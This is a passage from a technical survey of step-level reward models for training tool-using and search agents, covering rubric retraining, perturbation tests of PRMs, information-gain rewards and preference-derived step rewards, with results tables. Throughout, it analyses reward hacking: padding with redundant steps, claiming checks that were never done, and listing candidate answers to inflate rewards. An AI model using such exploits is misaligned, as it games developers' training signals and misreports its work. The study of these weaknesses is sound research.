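| 2WikiMultiHopQA, Llama-3.2-3B | 58.2 | 49.6 | 59.6 |
| MuSiQue, Qwen3-4B | 26.0 | 25.8 | 27.4 |
| MuSiQue, Llama-3.2-3B | 18.8 | 16.6 | 21.6 |

The frozen PRM did worse than the outcome reward in all six comparisons, and ARCO did better by 1.4 to 2.8 points, or 7 to 14 of the 500 questions in each test. This is the best evidence for renewal in tool use, but it doesn't isolate the effect of retraining, because the frozen PRM also differs from ARCO in design. When Tian and colleagues replaced the generated criteria with three fixed ones, the Qwen agent's score on HotpotQA fell from 42.8% to 38.0%. That comparison shows the value of writing criteria for each step, not of retraining. The results also come from the best saved version of each policy, so any later decline wouldn't appear in them.

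Keeping a reward model up to date takes substantial resources. ARCO trains a separate rubric model as large as the policy, starting from criteria and scores written by GPT-5.4. The policy learns from outcomes alone for the first few epochs so that the rubric model can catch up. Choudhury's method needs thousands of new rollouts in every round. Liu and colleagues list long-term maintenance among the practical burdens of reward models, along with labeling, training and scoring.

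Retraining also needs labels that are better than the reward model's own judgments. ARCO and AgentPRM get them from known outcomes. An airline that can't tell which refunds were correct would have to get labels from people or another LLM, and if it used an LLM, the new reward model would inherit that LLM's biases.

Some systems update only the written criteria. *LegalEvolver* (2026), which trains an agent to predict court judgments, scores each tool call against a rubric and keeps the rubrics fixed while the policy updates. It then revises the rubrics using the new policy's trajectories and tests the revised version on held-out cases. *EvoRubrics* (2026), which addresses open-ended writing rather than tool use, aims to update its rubric generator at the pace of individual training steps. Frequent updates leave the policy less time to exploit a weak criterion, but they make scores from different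 points in training harder to compare.

*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) trains its rubric generator on stored pairs of responses where the current rubrics failed, and keeps the judge that applies the rubrics frozen. New criteria can fix an omission, such as a missing fare check, but not a judge that counts the statement "I have confirmed the fare" as evidence of the check.

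*DR Tulu* (2025), which uses evolving rubrics to train research agents, includes a small experiment that shows how easy a fixed rubric can be to satisfy. The policy had to write a survey of retrieval-augmented generation without using tools. The only initial criterion was that the response mention the first paper to propose the technique, which it could do in a single sentence.

### Testing a reward model before training

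*EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) looks for weaknesses before a policy can exploit them. The researchers changed each of 4,687 solutions to mathematics problems in three ways meant to preserve its correctness: adding redundant steps, reordering independent steps, and adding expressions of confidence. Any change in the PRM's score is then unrelated to correctness. The first number in each cell of the table is the drop in correlation between score and correctness, and the second is the share of solutions whose score rose by more than 10%.

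| Reward model | Correlation before | Redundant steps | Reordering | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.38 | 0.13 / 22% | 0.15 / 33% | 0.01 / 7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.43 | 0.09 / 48% | 0.04 / 22% | 0.02 / 14% |
| Skywork PRM | 0.41 | 0.05 / 12% | 0.12 / 30% | 0.02 / 10% |
| DeepSeek PRM | 0.40 | 0.09 / 39% | 0.05 / 15% | 0.01 / 8% |
| RLHFlow PRM | 0.10 | −0.06 / 2% | −0.01 / 1% | 0.00 / 3% |

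The weaknesses differ between models. Reordering affected Math-Shepherd and Skywork most, while redundant steps affected Qwen and DeepSeek most. RLHFlow looks robust only because its scores correlated only weakly with correctness in the first place. In nearly every case, expressions of confidence weakened this correlation least, so a developer shouldn't assume a particular PRM has this bias without testing it.

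The way a developer combines step scores also matters. Shihab and colleagues show that if the overall score is an average, adding steps raises it exactly when the new steps score above the existing average on average. For example, if three steps average 0.6 and the agent adds three restatements that each score 0.9, the average rises to 0.75. If the overall score is instead the lowest step score, the restatements can't raise it.

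The reordering results are somewhat less reliable than the rest. Annotators checked 500 of the altered solutions and judged 11.3% of the reordered ones invalid. Shihab and colleagues removed invalid cases, but some may remain among the solutions the annotators didn't check.

Weaknesses were easier to find than to defend against. Shihab and colleagues tried rejecting solutions with unusual scores on Math-Shepherd, but this caught almost none of the altered solutions because their scores stayed within the normal range. A length penalty helped against redundant steps but not against reordering. Taking the lower of the PRM's score and an LLM critic's score worked best, with an AUROC of 0.72, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The critic and the PRM were different kinds of model, unlike the members of Choudhury's ensemble, whose scores all rose together.

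A PRM that passes such tests may still fail in training, as Tiwari and colleagues' Qwen PRM did, because the tests use a fixed set of changes while a policy in training keeps trying new ones. Shihab and colleagues tested only mathematics, but the approach should also work for agents. For example, an airline could take records of an agent handling refunds, add a repeated lookup or a claim about a check that never happened, and see whether the PRM's scores rise.

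If a test reveals a bias, a developer may be able to correct it inside the reward model. In *Causal Reward Adjustment*, Song, Song and colleagues (2025) search a PRM's internal activations for features that are unusually active on wrong steps the PRM scored highly. They then recompute each step's score with those features set to a range of typical values and take the weighted average. Using the corrected scores to choose among partial solutions raised average accuracy from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K. But the policy wasn't trained on these scores, so the results don't show whether training would teach it to exploit features that the correction missed. Song and colleagues also didn't test the method on tool-using agents.

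## Step rewards computed without an external reward model

Gating, shaping and retraining all still use a learned model to score steps, and are meant to limit its errors. Some developers have instead computed step rewards from information they already have, such as the correct answer, a record of which attempts succeeded, or the evidence that leads to the answer.

### Paying for evidence that makes the answer more likely

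Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-Based Policy Optimization* (IGPO), train search agents on questions with known answers. They argue that external reward models are costly and may introduce bias, and that Monte Carlo estimates are too noisy without many samples. In IGPO, a program measures after each search the probability that the agent would now give the correct answer, which the agent never sees. The reward for the search is the increase in the logarithm of that probability.

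Dou (2026), in *CIGPO*, applies the idea to an agent that reads documents from a fixed collection. The reward for turn t is

gain = log p(y\* | q, e₁ … e_t) − log p(y\* | q, e₁ … e_{t−1})

where y\* is the known answer, q is the question, e₁ to e_t are the pieces of evidence read so far, and p is the probability according to a reference model. If a document raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.10 to 0.40, the gain is ln(0.40/0.10) = ln 4 = 1.39. If the next document lowers it to 0.10 again, the gain is −1.39. Only the ratio matters, so a rise from 0.001 to 0.004 also earns 1.39, although the answer is still very unlikely.

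The gains in an attempt add up to the log of the final probability minus the log of the initial one. Reading a document a second time should therefore add almost nothing to the total, whereas a sum of PRM scores grows with every well-rated step.

IGPO computes step rewards from the current policy's probabilities, while CIGPO uses a frozen reference model. Dou gives three reasons for freezing it: the reward for the same evidence stays the same as the policy changes, GRPO already uses this model to penalize policy drift, and the results are stable and reproducible. Freezing also avoids a problem with memorization. If the current policy has memorized a training answer, it assigns that answer a probability close to 1 before the first search, so even a good search earns almost no reward.

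Strictly speaking, CIGPO still uses external scoring, because the frozen model is a learned model outside the policy. But that model is not trained to grade steps, and CIGPO uses it only to estimate the probability of an answer the developer knows to be correct.

### Results with search agents

IGPO normalizes the information gains and the outcome rewards separately within each group of attempts. It then credits each turn with its own normalized reward plus those of all later turns. Wang, Dai and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 to answer questions using Google Search, with these average F1 scores on seven question sets:

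| Policy size | Outcome reward only (GRPO) | Information gain only | Both (IGPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 32.3 | 34.6 | 48.9 |
| 7B | 51.9 | 53.5 | 60.2 |

Combining information gain with the outcome reward worked much better than using either alone. The smaller model gained more, which fits the paper's explanation that a weak agent often gets the same outcome reward on every attempt. On the 7B model, information gain alone beat the outcome reward on all four sets of questions that require several facts, but did worse on the three sets of simpler questions. The extra computation added less than 0.02% to a training step.

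The paper takes its figures for rival step-reward methods from other publications, so they don't show how information gain compares with a trained step scorer. The 8-point gain over GRPO also isn't comparable with the Tool-call Reward Model's gain of 1 to 2 points, because the agents, search tools and training settings differed.

In Dou's much smaller experiment, a 3-billion-parameter agent was trained on HotpotQA for 200 steps, with at most three turns per question and two attempts per group. With the outcome reward alone, the agent's F1 score rose from 0.252 to 0.430 after 50 steps, then fell to 0 by step 150 because every response was malformed. With information gain, its F1 was 0.429 after 50 steps and 0.518 after 200.

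Dou attributes the difference to groups in which both attempts are malformed. Each attempt gets a reward of −2, so the advantages are zero and training can't repair the agent. Information gain still varies between the attempts, so learning continues. This explains why the agent didn't recover, but not why it began to write malformed responses. Dou acknowledges that groups of two are unusually fragile and that another varying signal might have worked as well as information gain. Dou ran each method once and did no experiment to separate the effect of the reward from that of its normalization and weighting.

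Between steps 100 and 200, F1, which gives credit for partly matching answers, rose from 0.432 to 0.518, but the share of exactly correct answers fell from 24.2% to 15.0%. Dou suggests this may be because the agent found more relevant evidence but became less exact in its answers.

### When the probability rises or falls for the wrong reason

Both methods need a known answer, and a wrong or incomplete one produces wrong step rewards. Wang, Dai and colleagues give the example of the question "Who is the author of Childhood?", for which the dataset lists only Leo Tolstoy. The agent found a book of that title by Nathalie Sarraute, who is also a correct answer, and got a reward of −0.81. IGPO did worse than GRPO on about 3.6% of test questions, and they identify such ambiguous questions as the main cause. An outcome reward would also have marked Sarraute wrong, but IGPO penalizes the search as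 well.

The probability can also fall after a sensible search. In another published example, the agent has to find the birthday of a noblewoman's mother. It first looks up the noblewoman and finds her dates of birth and death. This search receives a reward of −0.39, perhaps because the page makes a wrong date more likely. The next two searches find the mother and her birthday, and receive 0.45 and 0.78. IGPO compensates for the negative reward by also crediting the first search with the later rewards. CIGPO gives each turn only its own gain, so the first search would keep its negative reward.

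The quality of these rewards depends on the quality of the model's probabilities. Dou notes that a poorly calibrated reference model gives a noisy reward, especially for long or ambiguous answers. In his experiments, individual gains ranged from −17 to +29, where +29 means the answer became about 4 trillion times more probable. His formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so long answers can produce larger gains than short ones. IGPO reduces this effect by averaging over the answer's tokens.

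A more basic problem is that evidence can raise the model's probability of the right answer without supporting that answer. In a variation of the refund example, the customer is right and the fare is refundable. The model initially gives the correct decision a probability of 0.5 (all probabilities in this example are invented).

| Step | Probability of the correct decision | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the customer's claim that the fare is refundable | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.47 |
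| Checks the fare conditions | 0.8 to 0.95 | 0.17 |

The claim gets a larger reward than the check only because it came first. Suppose GRPO compares two attempts, one that stops after the claim and one that goes on to check the fare. The three gains are 0.47, 0.47 and 0.17, which normalize to +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41. Both attempts end in a correct refund, so the outcome reward gives neither an advantage. Training would therefore discourage the fare check, for the same reason that pooled scores led Ma and colleagues' agent to make fewer calls.

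If the fare is non-refundable, the same claim lowers the probability of the correct decision, say from 0.5 to 0.2, and the gain is −0.92. Information gain would therefore penalize a false claim that a lenient judge might accept. But the reward depends on whether a claim points to the right answer, so, like an outcome reward, it reinforces taking the customer's word whenever the customer happens to be right.

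### Whether the agent can inflate its own gain

Wang, Dai and colleagues conclude from the run with information gain alone that their reward "is not subject to reward hacking". It may be harder to exploit than a PRM, because a policy earns nothing by writing "Thank you." or planning forever if neither makes the known answer more likely. But one kind of run without a collapse doesn't show that no exploit exists. Some of the PRM runs described earlier also improved for hundreds of steps before the policy found an exploit.

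IGPO may be exploitable because it calculates the probability from text that includes the agent's own reasoning as well as the search results. An agent could list every author it can think of after each search. If the right name is on the list, its probability likely rises, even if no document supports it. Dou's formula rules this out because it conditions only on the question and the evidence.

Wang, Dai and colleagues checked whether IGPO's reasoning leads to its answers. They took questions that agents trained with IGPO and GRPO had both answered correctly, removed the final answers, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro infer them from the reasoning. For the 7B agents, Gemini succeeded on 92.0% of the IGPO traces and 89.0% of the GRPO traces. This is mildly reassuring, but a trace that merely asserts the right answer would also pass, so the test doesn't show that the evidence supports the answer.

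Malformed responses in Dou's experiment also received a good deal of reward, with an average total gain of 2.97, compared with 4.06 for correct answers and 2.10 for well-formed wrong ones. The agent had evidently read useful documents before failing to produce a valid answer. Dou suggests excluding malformed turns from the calculation, a form of gating.

### Other measures of useful information

*TIPS* uses a teacher model to estimate the probability of the correct answer and uses changes in that estimate as potential-based shaping rewards. These rewards therefore depend on the teacher's calibration, just as CIGPO's rewards depend on the calibration of the reference model.

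A program can compute step rewards without model probabilities by looking for the answer in the search results. *Agentic Conversational Search with Contextualized Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Mo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) does this for short answers, giving the agent a bonus if the known answer appears anywhere in the retrieved passages. No model can hallucinate the match, but an irrelevant passage can still contain the answer. If the answer is "1990", any passage that mentions that year earns the bonus. The bonus also depends on the best search of the attempt, so another search can raise it but never lower it, which gives the agent a reason to keep searching.

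*InfoPO* (2026) measures information without reference to a correct answer. It compares the agent's next action with and without the latest feedback, and rewards the turn that obtained the feedback if the feedback changed what the agent was likely to do. This suits conversations where the agent must find out what the user wants. But false information can change an agent's behavior as much as true information. In the refund example, the customer's claim moves the agent from checking the fare to issuing the refund, so the claim could count as the most informative message in the conversation. *InfoPO* also uses an outcome reward, which would have to correct this mistake.

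Information gain may be safer as a guide to exploration than as a reward. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lets a search agent branch into several continuations and explore those with higher information gain more often. The reward depends mainly on whether the final answer is correct, so a branch with a misleadingly high gain uses up attempts but receives little reward if they end in wrong answers. The paper reports average accuracy improvements over the strongest baseline of 2.9% for a 3B model and 1.8% for a 7B model.

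### Deriving step rewards from whole attempts

Where there is no single correct answer, developers may still know which of two attempts went better. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Process Reward Learning for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, turn such preferences into step rewards. Their method, OPRL, trains a second language model alongside the policy. For each task it pairs a successful attempt with a failed one and trains the second model to make the actions of the successful attempt relatively more probable. The reward for an action is

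step reward = β × log( probability under the second model / probability under the previous policy )

with β = 0.05. Suppose the previous policy checked the fare with probability 0.2 and the second model gives that action 0.4. The reward is 0.05 × ln 2, or 0.035. If accepting the customer's claim goes from 0.5 to 0.25, it earns −0.035. OPRL normalizes these rewards over all steps in the group and adds them to the advantage from the outcome.

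OPRL needs no step labels, but it still scores steps with an external reward model, a learned model separate from the policy.

Its training objective also leaves the individual step scores largely undetermined, because it compares attempts only by the sum of those scores. If a successful attempt contains a fare check and a polite greeting, the model can fit the comparison by crediting either one. It has to learn which of them matters from many other pairs of attempts.

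Liu, Wang and colleagues tested OPRL in WebShop, a simulated online store, and VisualSokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets. They compared it with RLOO, an outcome-only method that measures each attempt against the average of the others, and with two other methods that give finer rewards. GiGPO uses no reward model and compares actions taken in the same situation by their later results. PRIME learns a reward for every token. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs.

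| Method | WebShop | VisualSokoban |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO (outcome only) | 77.4 ± 1.1 | 86.3 ± 0.6 |
| GiGPO (no reward model) | 84.1 ± 3.9 | 85.9 ± 2.6 |
| PRIME (learned token rewards) | 81.5 ± 1.8 | Not tested |
| OPRL (learned step rewards) | 86.5 ± 2.8 | 91.7 ± 1.2 |

In WebShop, OPRL's learned rewards had no clear advantage over GiGPO, which uses no reward model, because OPRL's lead was smaller than the variation between runs. In VisualSokoban, OPRL led by 5.8 points, much more than the variation between runs. GiGPO depends on different attempts reaching the same situation, which Liu, Wang and colleagues consider rare in open-ended conversations.

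VisualSokoban also has its own step penalties, so programmed and learned step rewards can be compared directly. In single runs, the outcome reward alone reached 85.9%, adding the programmed penalties raised this to 87.5%, and OPRL's learned step rewards reached 93.0%. However, a penalty for taking steps is a weak baseline because it encourages short solutions without identifying which push was a mistake.

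In SOTOPIA, a role-playing test of social skills, no program checked whether the policy succeeded. OPRL instead counted a conversation as a success if its goal-completion score was above 6 out of 10. On hard scenarios, it raised a Llama 3.1 agent's score from 7.92 to 8.06 in conversations with a copy of itself and from 6.68 to 7.16 in conversations with GPT-4o. The paper reports these gains as 14% and 48%, but they are 0.14 and 0.48 points, or about 2% and 7% of the starting scores.

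### Why preferences don't prevent reward hacking

The second model learns whatever distinguishes successful attempts from failed ones. If successful refund agents often write "I have confirmed the fare", the model may reward that sentence as well as the act of checking the fare. Because OPRL updates the model at every training step, the error should shrink once failed attempts contain the sentence too. But if every attempt at a task fails, the model has no successful attempt to learn from, and the step scores alone determine the advantages.

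In a setting like SOTOPIA, the preferences come from a fallible scorer. If the scorer marked failed conversations as successes because of their confident tone, OPRL would spread that bias over the individual steps.

Liu, Wang and colleagues argue that their step rewards amount to potential-based shaping and preserve the best policies. Their proof assumes that the second model fits the preferences perfectly, so it doesn't guarantee this for an imperfect model. In their training curves, the step reward and the outcome reward both rose and the attempts became shorter, with no sign of the divergence that Choudhury saw with AgentPRM. But they report the best validation score in WebShop and VisualSokoban, so the results table wouldn't show a later decline.

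### Intermediate facts that the developer already knows

A developer who builds a task can know its intermediate steps in advance. *InfoAgent* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2025) generates research questions from trees of linked Wikipedia entries. It replaces names and dates with vaguer descriptions, such as "a famous physicist" for "Albert Einstein" and "early 1990s" for "1992". The agent has to identify several of these entries and combine what it learns about them. The tree therefore contains facts the agent might need to reach the answer, and a program, rather than a learned judge, could reward the agent for finding them.

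According to Wang, Dai and colleagues, StepSearch rewards each step by how closely the retrieved documents match evidence that the developers marked as correct in advance. They object that preparing this evidence takes a lot of work and can introduce annotators' biases. When Ma and colleagues tried several rewards on the same search agent, StepSearch's reward did worse than the outcome reward alone, while learned tool-call scores at their best weight did better.

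One weakness of such rewards is that finding a fact is only loosely related to solving the task. An agent can collect facts without connecting them, or reach the answer by a route that skips some of them. It can also earn the bonus for retrieving the fare conditions and then ignore those conditions, as it could with the Tool-call Reward Model.
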